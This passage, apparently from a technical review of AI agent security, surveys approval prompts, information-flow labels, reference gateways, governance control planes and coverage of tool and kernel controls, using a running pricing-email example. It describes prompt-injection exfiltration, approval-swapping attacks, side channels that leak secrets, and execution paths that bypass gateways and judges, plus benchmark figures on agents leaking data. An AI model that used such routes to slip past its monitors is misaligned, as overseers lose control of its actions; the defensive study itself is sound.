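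In 99 scripted chains of two to eight steps, the software made the expected decision every time. To measure leakage, Muruaga forced an agent to make the attacker's tool call on AgentDojo. The software cut the success rate of attacks that send data or money out from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero. These runs mainly tested the forbidden combinations rather than delegation, and the result depends on the list of those combinations being complete. On InjecAgent, removing one forbidden pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. The rate at which agents completed legitimate work also fell, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the held actions and by 13.9 points when the system refused them.

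### What approvals cost

A person who has to approve hundreds of actions stops reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents that work on files and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the action went through under automatic approval, often because users had switched off prompts they found too frequent. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. The reports come from people who had problems, so the figures don't show how common approval fatigue is among all users.

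Organisations can reduce the number of prompts by letting one approval cover more. Microsoft's planned approval screen lets the user approve a tool for the whole session, and AWS describes lasting grants for routine operations that match a pattern. Neither asks the user again when the content of the next email changes. Some products ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies only one approach claimed to combine few prompts with high security, which is to interrupt the user only for risky actions. It found no product that had adopted this approach.

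People also approve harmful requests when they do read them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

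| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

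More information helped, although it roughly doubled the time per decision. The advantage of the last screen over the full log could be due to chance, since the interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Each session lasted only about 20 minutes, so the study didn't measure fatigue. The volunteers saw an unsafe request half the time, so they may also have been more alert than an employee who rarely sees one.

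For the pricing email in Mouzouni's test, strong approval establishes that Dana herself pressed the button, but not that she noticed the discount floor in the third paragraph. She would be unlikely to notice it if the prompt showed only the client's address and the subject line. On each of the two more detailed screens in Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers still approved 7 of 30 requests whose danger depended on several earlier steps. To warn Dana at all, the approval screen needs a reliable record of which sources went into the email.

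## Tracking data after the agent has read it

Dana's agent may both read the discount floor and email the client, and neither permission check tracks whether the figure ends up in the email. Information-flow control tracks this by labeling each piece of data, copying the label to anything derived from it, and comparing the label with the recipient before anything is sent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits such labels to work by Denning in 1976. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to any builder who can adopt only one advanced mechanism.

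### The discount floor on its way to an email

The simplest labels mark data as public or secret. A more useful label lists the people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use such labels in Fides, a system they built at Microsoft. When an agent combines sources whose permitted readers are $S_1, \dots, S_n$, only people who could read every source may read the result:

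$$S_{\text{out}} = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_n$$

A tool call that sends the result to recipients $R$ may run only if $R \subseteq S_{\text{out}}$.

Suppose the people involved are Dana, Femi in finance, and Carla, who works for the client.

| Step | Readers of the new data | Readers of the agent's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request arrives | everyone | everyone |
| The agent reads the client's past orders | Dana, Femi, Carla | Dana, Femi, Carla |
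| The agent reads the discount floor | Dana, Femi | Dana, Femi |
| The agent writes a summary | Dana, Femi | Dana, Femi |
| The agent asks to email the summary to Carla | – | the system refuses the call |

The summary gets its label from the model's inputs, so its wording doesn't affect the label. The model could round the price floor, translate it into French or describe it as "some room below list price", and the system would still block an email of the text to Carla but allow one to Femi. A scanner that searched for the number would miss all three versions.

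Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used, so the basic version of this scheme gives every response the labels of everything in the context. This is safe, but it also blocks harmless messages. If the agent reads the floor and then writes Carla one line to confirm a meeting, the system refuses to send the email.

### Releasing data on purpose

The proposal has to contain a price, and the agent works it out after reading the floor. The price therefore inherits the floor's label, and a strict system would block every quote. Someone with the authority must approve its release, a step called declassification. Dana's company might allow a price to go to the client named in the task once the pricing tool has checked it against the floor. The release still reveals a little, since Carla can infer that the floor is no higher than her quoted price.

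Fides also labels data by integrity, as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted. Zhou and Zhang define endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification, as letting less trusted data influence a protected decision. If the client's requirements document has entered the context, Fides can refuse any consequential tool call that the model then proposes, because an injected instruction might have caused it.

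Costa and colleagues discuss enforcing only one of the two checks. With the reader check alone, an injected instruction can still trigger an email, but only to people entitled to its contents. With the integrity check alone, the agent can send the floor to Carla as long as no untrusted text was in its context. They consider this acceptable because one can assume that a release in a trusted context was intentional. That assumption suits a defence against attackers, but it fails when the agent mentions the floor as a helpful remark, and Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted. A company worried about accidental leaks therefore needs the reader check.

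### How Fides keeps the context clean

Fides avoids much of the bluntness by hiding some data from the model. When a tool returns data whose label is stricter than the context's, Fides stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. If the agent opened the pricing rules after reading the past orders, it would see the list price, provided Carla may know it, but only a variable's name in place of the floor price. Its context would keep the old label, so it could still write to Carla about the meeting. It could also attach the variable to an email for Femi without reading the contents.

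When the agent needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, and the context then takes on the stricter label. Or it can use the Dual LLM pattern and ask a second, isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. Fides adds the answer's format to its label and ranks formats by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. Dana's agent could ask whether a 12% discount is permitted, and a policy could allow the one-bit answer into an email that may not contain the floor itself.

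A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but ten well-chosen questions are enough to determine a percentage to one decimal place. Fides's rule for combining labels still treats two yes-or-no answers together as yes-or-no data, so a company that relied on this kind of declassification would need a separate limit on the number of questions.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that protected data can't flow directly into a place whose readers aren't entitled to it. The proof does not cover what an observer infers from the agent's choices. If the agent emails Carla only when the floor leaves room for a discount, she can learn something about the floor from receiving the email, whatever it contains. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out. To guarantee it, the system would have to forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the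 agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues judge too restrictive. Their model also leaves out timing.

Trusted code around each tool has to assign the right labels, because a wrong label silently defeats the check. By default, Fides also treats replies to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. If the agent stored the floor in its memory and recalled it a month later for somebody in HR, the label would have to stay with the stored text, and the system would have to check the reply too. Costa and colleagues say their design allows for checking replies.

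On AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, Fides stopped every attack once it had suitable policies. Attacks still worked without the policy checks, so hiding data in variables isn't a defence by itself. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a reasoning model. With the checks off, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. These figures are for injected instructions and don't measure how often an agent that isn't under attack would send the wrong fact to the wrong person.

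### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, takes the separation further. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a privileged model that sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, while a quarantined model handles untrusted content. An interpreter runs the plan, tags every value with its origin and permitted uses, and applies a policy before each tool call.

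For Dana, the plan might read the requirements document, have the quarantined model extract the quantity, compute a price and send an email. The plan is written before any software opens the document, so an instruction hidden there can't add a step, although it could still supply a false quantity. The system labels each value separately instead of labeling the whole context. The email to Carla carries the labels of the values used to write it, so a note about a meeting would be allowed even if another part of the plan had used the floor.

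The interpreter leaves some side channels open. In Tallam and Miller's example, a plan makes one harmless web request for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who can see the access log can learn the number by counting the requests. An error that occurs only for certain secret values leaks one bit each time. They also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's own prompt and does not inspect the agent's final text, and they want a formal proof of its guarantees.

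Tracking data this way requires extra model calls and policy upkeep. Tallam and Miller estimate that a task in which the quarantined model reviews ten emails could take over ten seconds, though they base this on typical GPT-4 response times and did not time CaMeL. Every tool needs its own policy function, and an organisation with hundreds of tools will accumulate duplicate and conflicting policies.

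Estimates of how much useful work CaMeL still completes differ. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%, but their reference leads to an unrelated paper. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, ran the released code through an adapter with GPT-4o-mini. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, against 59 for their own system. A small model may be bad at writing CaMeL's plans, and the adapter may also have lowered the score, so the gap between 67% and 30% may reflect the test conditions as much as the design.

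### When labels are too strict

Under the intersection rule, the set of permitted readers can only shrink as the agent reads more. An agent that opens one payroll record in the morning can write only to payroll staff for the rest of the session, whatever the later messages contain. Coarse labels also restrict the agent more than necessary. If the company labels the whole pricing file with the strictest label of any line in it, the agent can't tell Carla the delivery times listed on the next page.

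Hiding data in variables doesn't help when the agent's next step depends on the hidden content. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user asking the agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list. The agent has to read the list to know which tools to call, and its context then takes on the list's label. An agent that only forwards or summarises a document doesn't have this problem.

A company can make the labels less restrictive by applying them to individual fields instead of whole files and by starting a fresh context for each task. Costa and colleagues cite a method that works out which messages influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, so that it carries only their labels. These measures take effort, and a company may be tempted to grant exceptions whenever the agent gets stuck instead. That returns the decision to a person who may be approving requests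 without reading them.

Labels can also be too loose. Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that, of the mechanisms they survey, only information-flow control covers both inferences across sessions and leaks from combining data. Reader sets only partly prevent the combination leaks. Suppose Carla may see each of two facts, but together they reveal another client's order. The intersection of the two reader sets still includes Carla, so the email goes out. Preventing this takes an extra rule about the combination, which a system can apply if it keeps a labelled history of what the agent has read.

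### What several agents leak to each other

Dana's agent passes its draft to a checking agent, so data now moves through messages and shared memory as well as tool calls. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much sensitive data travels this way. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally among healthcare, finance, legal and corporate work, and half include an attack. Each scenario has a "vault" of sensitive fields, typically 29, and an allowed set of the fields the task requires, typically three.

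A leak occurs when a vault field outside the allowed set turns up in any channel:

$$\exists\, v \in V \setminus A,\ \exists\, j : \ \text{sim}(v, C_j) > 0.72$$

Here $V$ is the vault, $A$ is the allowed set, $C_j$ is the content of channel $j$, and sim is a similarity score, so paraphrases count as well as exact copies. Detection uses planted markers, pattern matching and a model judge.

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran every scenario on each of five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, and obtained 4,979 usable traces. Final outputs leaked data in 27.2% of the two-agent runs, compared with 43.2% of the single-agent runs. In the two-agent runs, messages between the agents leaked data in 68.8% of cases, shared memory in 46.7%, and at least one of the three channels in 68.9%. Adding a second agent thus reduced leaks in the final answer but increased total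 exposure. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction may be partly due to the prompts, since the coordinator received a more structured task than the single agent did.

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Output clean, internal channel leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
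| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

An audit that read only final outputs would have missed about 60% of the traces that leaked, or 2,076 of about 3,430. The paper's abstract understates this when it reports that such audits "miss 41.7% of violations". The 41.7% is a share of all 4,979 traces, including those that did not leak, and equals the difference in percentage points between the 68.9% that leaked somewhere and the 27.2% that leaked in the final output.

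Messages leaked about as often with or without an attack, in 69.3% of runs with no attack, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, without attacks, messages leaked in only 28–35% of cases. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks in the main experiment, but the rate there was just as high without them. Some other difference between the two set-ups must have halved the rate, so the 68.8% shouldn't be read as a typical figure for multi-agent systems.

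All five models date from 2024, and every multi-agent run used two agents. Results ranged from 28.1% to 96.2%, so the choice of model matters a great deal, but these results can't predict how a 2026 model would do.

### Whether sharing inside one system is a leak

El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark counts a leak when one agent passes another more than the task requires, such as a salary or a diagnosis, even if both agents work for the same person and nobody else can see their messages. They distinguish this oversharing from the added risk that somebody later obtains the data, and from an actual breach, in which an unauthorised party does obtain it. They defend counting oversharing by citing data protection law, which under a strict reading requires organisations to minimise internal sharing too, and they don't claim that every counted leak is a breach.

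The rule for counting leaks is slightly unclear. The formula exempts the allowed fields, but a table of definitions in the same paper treats all vault data as unauthorised for internal sharing. If the scoring followed the table, some of the counted leaks were fields that the second agent needed.

Whether a message between agents is a leak depends on its reader set. A message queue or shared memory is a destination, and its recipients $R$ are all the people and agents who can read it. If only Dana's two agents can read their messages, the discount floor's label allows them to pass it between them. If the checking agent also serves HR, or if contractors can read the message logs, the same message is cross-domain leakage. El Yagoubi and colleagues don't report who could read each channel, so their rates measure how much data would be exposed if someone unauthorised gained access.

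Controls at the edge of the system don't stop leaks through internal channels such as agents' messages and memory. In a set of harmless tasks chosen to provoke disclosure, a filter on final answers cut output leakage from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. A privacy instruction in the prompt reduced internal leakage only to 29%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built an interceptor that removes fields from messages and memory unless the receiving channel is allowed to hold them. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where the agents needed to share data. Forbidding agents to share any sensitive data with each other reduced task completion much more, to 35–65% in 50 scenarios designed to test this.

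### Giving agents references instead of data

SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid's system, keeps protected plaintext away from agents. When an agent reads a protected record, a gateway outside the agent's process stores the raw value and returns an unpredictable reference and a short summary. The agent can plan with the summary and put the reference into messages, memory or later tool calls. The gateway ties the reference to one caller, one session, an expiry time and a list of permitted destinations, so it is meaningless to anyone who finds it in a log.

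To send an email, the agent proposes a request. The gateway adds the authenticated caller and session and writes the whole request $\rho$ in a fixed format, from which it computes a digest

$$h = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{Canon}(\rho))$$

where $k$ is a key the agent never sees. The policy engine approves or denies that digest. A separate executor, the only component that can reach the mail service, recomputes the digest and sends the email only if it matches an approved one. At that point the executor replaces the references with the real values. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the digest no longer matches and the email stays where it is. In 29 scripted tests of this path, the executor rejected all 25 forged or altered requests and accepted all four valid ones.

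Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentLeak's 496 attacked scenarios with GPT-4o-mini. Data leaked in 16 of them (3.2%), 15 through the final output, one through a message between agents and none through shared memory. Without a defence, 94% of the scenarios leaked. The figure was also 94% with Faramesh, which only authorises actions, because the agents already held the plaintext when it checked their tool calls. SecureClaw completed 74.6% of the attacked tasks and 77.0% of 500 harmless ones. The test software automatically confirmed the release of final answers when policy allowed it, and Ma and Schmid didn't measure how many tasks would have failed if a user hadn't confirmed the release.

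An ablation that switched off parts of the system in turn shows which part stops the internal leaks. It tested each configuration on 24 attacked and 24 harmless scenarios.

| Parts switched on | Messages leaked (attacked) | Memory leaked (attacked) | Any leak (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| References and executor check | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| References only | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
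| Executor check only | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Neither | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

The references account for the protection. The executor check adds nothing on these channels, as expected from its design, because the executor acts only on requests to the outside world. However, the sample is small, and a difference of five to zero in 24 cases is barely enough to exclude chance. The sample was also easier than the full benchmark. With neither part switched on, messages leaked in a quarter of the attacked cases, compared with 93% for an undefended agent on all 496.

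The summaries are the weak point because they automatically declassify whatever fixed rules let through. The gateway replaces identifiers such as email addresses and account numbers with tokens, but keeps up to 512 characters of free text per field. In Ma and Schmid's example, the summary of an invoice gives the vendor, the due date and the amount. They compared 122 pairs of records that differed in a single secret. The difference showed in the summaries of 35 pairs, including every pair where the secret was in ordinary text near the start of a field. A sentence in the pricing rules that states the discount floor would reach Dana's agent intact.

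SecureClaw also protects only the fields that somebody has marked as sensitive. When Ma and Schmid made the gateway miss protected fields at random, a 1% miss rate leaked protected values in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios, and a 20% miss rate leaked them in 85. Marking too many fields did little harm. Wrongly marking up to 20% of harmless fields left task completion at about 82%, because an unnecessary reference doesn't restrict where the rest of the agent's work may go, whereas an unnecessary label on its context would. A detector that judged fields by their names and types, without seeing the values, found 99.2% of the protected ones, but 117 of 996 tasks still had at least one exposed field. With a more cautious version that used only the database schema, no protected values got through in any of the 996 tasks, and the agent completed 85.9% of them. AgentLeak's tasks typically need only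 three of 29 fields, though. A cautious setting would hurt an agent more if it had to reason about most of what it reads, for example to set a price.

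## Putting policy, session state and audit in a governance control plane

A governance control plane keeps identities, rules, session history and logs in one place outside the agents, and makes the decisions that the other controls carry out. Dana's company might by now have a search filter, a tool proxy, approval rules and labels on its data. Without a control plane, each has its own settings and log, so somebody has to update all of them when she moves to finance. If a salary turns up in a client's inbox, an investigator has to reconstruct its route from several logs, none of which covers the whole task.

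### What the term covers

In a computer network, the control plane decides where traffic should go and the data plane carries it. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to agents. It is modeled on OpenFlow, a networking design in which a central program sets the rules that many switches follow. The control plane holds the policies, session history and audit records. A separate "action plane" carries the agents' actions and checks each one against those policies just before it takes effect. Emails and query results travel through other parts of the system, not the control plane.

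Other writers use "control plane" more loosely. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents themselves as becoming the control plane through which organisations read and operate software. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists Microsoft Foundry and Agent 365 as "cloud control planes", although both also check tool calls before they reach the tools. A company buying a control plane therefore has to find out whether the product makes policy decisions, enforces them or does both.

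### One request through the parts

Suppose Dana's agent has finished the proposal and tries to email it to Carla, who works for the client.

| Part | What happens to the email |
|---|---|
| Enforcement point | holds the email and describes it to the control plane |
| Agent registry | confirms which agent this is, who is responsible for it and that it acts for Dana |
| Policy store | supplies the rules on external email |
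| Session history | shows that the agent has read the discount floor during this task |
| Decision service | combines the request, the rules and the history, and concludes that Dana must approve |
| Approval service | sends Dana the request and records exactly what she approved |
| Log | records the request, the rule, the evidence and the outcome |
| Revocation | lets an administrator withdraw the agent's access before its next action |

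The description has to follow the same format however the agent acts. In OpenAgentFlow, every action becomes a record

$$e = \langle s, a, c, \tau, o, p, \pi, m, t \rangle$$

with the session $s$, the agent $a$, the channel $c$ (such as a tool call or a click on a screen), the type of action $\tau$, its target $o$, the content $p$, what the system knows about the content's origin $\pi$, further policy information $m$ and the time $t$. One rule about external email then covers both the mail tool and the "send" button on a web page.

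The registry's answer depends on the time of the request. In the design that Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes, permissions narrow along a delegation chain, as they do in Muruaga's, and each one also expires:

$$A(t) = \{\, c \in C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_n \;:\; t < \text{expiry}(c) \,\}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of permissions of the $i$-th member of the chain. If one of Dana's permissions expires at noon, her agents and any agents they have delegated to lose it then too.

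Tallam lists six outcomes besides allowing or blocking an action. The system can pause the action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll it back afterwards. For Dana's email, modifying could mean removing the paragraph that mentions the floor.

Attackers can exploit an approval that isn't tied to one exact action and a single use. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system with four separate roles: a planner proposes actions, a policy gate judges them, an executor carries them out and an auditor reviews the log. Early versions had two faults that only running attacks revealed. The gate approved a description of the action, so an attacker could get approval for one file and swap in another before the action ran. In two of seven variations of this attack, the system deleted a decoy file. Approvals could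 also be reused, and the system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to do so. After the fixes, each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and expires on first use. Checking the bytes again just before execution raised the share of blocked attacks on approved actions from 61.3% to 90.3%, in a set of 31 cases.

Because the enforcement point checks the current rules at every action, a rule change, including a revocation, applies from the next action onwards. Chen and colleagues tested a similar case by adding rules while their system was running. The system handled 27 of 30 cases correctly, and the three failures came from how the new rules matched actions, not from delays in applying them.

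### A violation that no single step shows

In an example from Chen and colleagues, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent works the figures into a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each agent has permission for its own step, and the sales agent may never have seen where the figures came from, but payroll data has still left the company. Checking each request separately would not catch this, so the system has to compare the email with what other agents read earlier in the session.

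Tallam describes a rule that, much like SEAgent's, blocks messages to outsiders once the session includes a confidential read:

$$\text{deny } send(x, r) \quad \text{if } r \text{ is outside the company and } \exists\, read(d) \in h \text{ with } d \text{ confidential}$$

where $x$ is the message, $r$ the recipient and $h$ the session history. It would stop the payroll report, but it would also stop harmless messages, as a label on the agent's whole context does.

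OpenAgentFlow is more selective. When a protected source returns a value, such as a phone number from the company's contacts, the system stores the value with its source. It then searches later messages and documents for that value, even if a different agent wrote them. It ignores what agents report about the origin of their text, because a compromised agent could misreport it. It made the right decision in 19 of the 20 cases that tested this tracking, some of which had forged or missing origin information.

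Matching values fails when the wording changes. In Chen and colleagues' main test, the remaining errors came mostly from disguised values that the matcher missed and harmless strings that looked like protected ones. Instead of values, a control plane could store labels like those Fides attaches, which don't fail when the wording changes.

The history includes only data that the system observes. If an agent reads payroll through a route that nobody connected to the control plane, the matcher has no record of that data to compare against. To recognise salaries and client prices later, the history has to store them or something derived from them. This makes it an internal channel containing data from every domain, so it needs access rules at least as strict as those of its sources.

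### A library, a gateway or the operating system

Developers can put the enforcement point inside the agent's own program, between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system underneath both.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit supplies policies, approvals and audit functions that can run inside the agent's program. A check there can have access to tool arguments and, in some designs, the session. Zou and colleagues object that the agent and the toolkit's policy engine share one process, and therefore memory. They quote the toolkit's description of itself as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Code that runs in that process could in principle alter or disable the check. This is mainly a danger when an agent loads plugins or runs code there, since a model that only writes text has no direct access to the program's memory. Zou and colleagues also point out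 that a check on a tool's arguments doesn't control what the tool does next. For example, the tool may start another program that can do more than the arguments suggested.

Zou and colleagues are proposing a rival system, and they base their criticism on a comparison of architectures, not on an attack on the toolkit. Their criticism also applies to only one way of using the toolkit. Toyoda and colleagues ran its enforcement module as a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tool servers. An agent can't access a gateway's memory. The gateway receives the full content of each request that the agent sends through it, as Uppala's tool proxy does, but it can't check requests that bypass it.

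*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file access, program start and network connection. It uses eBPF, which runs small, restricted programs inside the Linux kernel. When a program reads a protected source, such as a file of passwords, ActPlane labels the program and passes the label on to any files it writes and programs it starts. A rule can then block any labelled program from connecting to an outside address. This applies information-flow control to programs and files instead of an agent's context.

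To test it, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects, such as running the tests before saving a change. They produced 190 recorded sessions. Some broke a rule openly, while others hid the violation in a script or a harmless-looking file. The table shows how often the agent complied without wrongful interference.

| Control | Sessions with the right outcome |
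|---|---|
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% |
| A language model judging each call | 48.4% |
| Fides | 48.9% |
| ActPlane, with a bare refusal | 53.7% |
| ActPlane, with an explanation of the rule | 75.8% |

ActPlane's advantage came mainly from hidden violations, which the controls on tool calls almost never detected. Zheng and colleagues included these because ActPlane is designed to catch them, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work. Explaining refusals mattered as much as where the rules were enforced. The agent went on to comply in 97.7% of detected violations when told which rule it had broken, compared with 31.4% after a bare refusal. However, the version with explanations also disrupted 18 of the 76 sessions that broke no rule, compared with one for the version without them, mostly because the translated rules were too broad.

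A second test used 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent into unsafe acts, such as sending out passwords. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). It also stepped in on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. It missed harmful chat messages, unsafe text inside files, and changes made inside a service, such as an upload to a file server. Dana's email would be a similar problem, because the kernel can detect that the agent has opened the pricing file and connected to the mail server, but ActPlane doesn't examine the message's content. ActPlane added only 1.9% to 8.4% to the time that tasks took.

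### How much of an agent's activity a control sees

All of these controls judge only the actions that reach them. Coverage is the share that do:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{actions the control checked}}{\text{actions the agent attempted}}$$

A control's coverage limits how many attacks it can block. A control that blocks 96% of the attacks it checks, but checks only 7 of every 15 actions, would block about 45% of attacks spread evenly across all actions. An attacker who knew which actions went unchecked would succeed more often.

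Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent can act, including tool calls over a network, direct network connections, background programs that keep running after the call that started them ends, and jobs handed to a scheduler. They then worked out which paths a control in each position should be able to check.

| Position of the control | Paths it should always check, of 15 | What it can read |
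|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | the full tool request |
| Gateway that also handles tool servers on the same machine | 3 | the full tool request |
| Inside the agent's program | 5 | tool arguments and, in some designs, the session |
| Operating system kernel | 13 | file paths, network addresses and process history |

The control points that can inspect the most data cover the fewest paths. Five paths, including background programs, bypass every control above the kernel, so adding a gateway to an in-process check lets the company inspect more data but doesn't cover those paths. Gateways were the largest group in Toyoda and colleagues' classification of existing products.

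Their tool, guardscope, checks such predictions on running systems. It replays 15 fixed actions through a real agent program without a language model, then compares the control's log with the log of a separate recorder in the kernel. An action counts as checked if the control evaluated it, as bypassed if it took effect without evaluation, and as prevented if something other than the policy, such as a network block, stopped it. The recorder is needed because the control's log can't show actions that never reached the control.

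Microsoft's gateway combined with the agent program's own permission check evaluated all seven tool calls among the 15 actions, but none of the other eight actions, which connected directly to the network, started programs, wrote files or read credentials. ActPlane checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. The one it missed was a type of network message that it doesn't yet monitor. Toyoda and colleagues ran them separately, but the two systems would together have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

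ActPlane's result also shows that a real product can check far fewer paths than its position allows. A control in the kernel could check 13 of the 15 paths, but only if its developers write a check for each. The 15 replayed actions used just four of the paths, so most of the table above comes from analysis. Coverage also doesn't show whether a control decides correctly, since a gateway with a rule that allows everything would still check every call sent through it.

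### Which layer did the work

OpenAgentFlow passes each action through up to four stages: explicit rules, a search for protected values and their sources, a check by a language model, and a final review of anything still unclear. It was tested on 200 cases, some of which involved data moving between agents, and decided 191 correctly. It blocked 147 of 153 attacks (96.08%) and wrongly blocked 3 of 47 harmless actions (6.38%). With so few harmless actions, the true false-block rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 17%.

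Chen and colleagues say that the clearest gains came from violations that depended on the session's history. In a separate suite of 300 cases, the rules and value matching alone decided 280 correctly and the complete system 282, so the language model and the added rules accounted for two cases. The suite favours fixed rules because it mostly covered situations that the rules anticipated. The rules and value matching took less than half a millisecond for 99% of actions.

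Fixed rules could settle fewer cases on 1,220 recorded actions from AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. OpenAgentFlow sent 502 of the actions to a language model for final review, including 346 of the 352 unsafe ones, so the model caught nearly all the attacks that the system stopped. The earlier stages were useful because they kept harmless actions away from the model. When the same model reviewed all 1,220 actions alone, it caught 98.6% of the unsafe ones, compared with 96.6% for the full system, but it also blocked 11.4% of the safe ones, compared with 2.0%.

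Jing's study separates the layers more clearly. It tested how often a system allowed 117 disguised commands that the policy should have stopped, such as one to delete a protected file that is referred to by an unusual path.

| Set-up | Attacks allowed |
|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 115 (98.3%) |
| Rules that check the text of each command | 51 (43.6%) |
| The full policy layer | 36 (30.8%) |
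| The full policy layer and an operating system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) |

The policy layer alone let 30.8% of the attacks through, because an attacker can write the same command in many ways. Adding the sandbox, which limits where a program can write, cut this to 7.7%. Jing stresses this because quoting only the first and last figures would credit the policy layer with the sandbox's effect.

The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox, so Jing reran some of the attacks on the real sandbox. Five of the 66 that could be evaluated took effect (7.6%), but they were not the five that the model had predicted. Only one was a clear escape, in which a command deleted a file on a different drive. The whole set-up also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). All six refusals came from the sandbox, which blocked a temporary folder that the policy allowed. Making the two agree should prevent many of these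 refusals.

Jing also gave three current models a prompt that told them to seek approval before any dangerous action. Of 59 disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 allowed 53, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. A request for approval counted as allowing the attack, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own request. This makes the models look worse than they would with a person present. GPT-6 Astra, for example, asked for approval in about a third of all calls. Still, the results are consistent with the tests of older models given permission rules in their prompts.

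The attacks in Jing's study were designed to damage a Windows computer, so 7.7% is not a leakage rate. A sandbox that limits where an agent can write files wouldn't stop Dana's agent from including the discount floor in an email it has permission to send.

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, combines four layers: a sandbox, a language model that judges whether each tool call fits the task, signed tokens for messages between agents, and an append-only log. Together they intercepted 96% of malicious calls in a test of 100 cases, with a median delay of about 980 ms, all but about 18 ms of which came from the judge. In a larger test without the other layers, five different judges intercepted 93.0% to 98.5% of 457 malicious calls. The judge was therefore probably responsible for most of the full system's interceptions, particularly as a log can't block anything.

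Judges also blocked between 3.2% and 37.7% of harmless calls, depending on the model and language. Even at 3.2%, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 calls are malicious, a judge that catches 93% of attacks and wrongly blocks 3.2% of harmless calls stops 93 attacks and about 317 harmless calls, so only 23% of its alarms are real. Ge gives the 23% figure for the best judge that a company can run on its own computers, but it matches the results of GPT-4o-mini, a cloud model. The same calculation gives about 9% for the best local judge. Ge also used GPT-4o-mini to write the test cases, and assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the judge. An attacker who could try repeatedly would probably get more calls through.

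### Faults in the control plane

A control plane failure affects every agent that depends on it. If the rules are missing or the log is unavailable, the safe response is to refuse the action. Jing deliberately broke parts of the system in 32 cases, for example by corrupting the policy file or making the log unwritable, and the system refused the action in 87.5% of them. It did not refuse in the other four, so an organisation should test this behaviour before relying on it.

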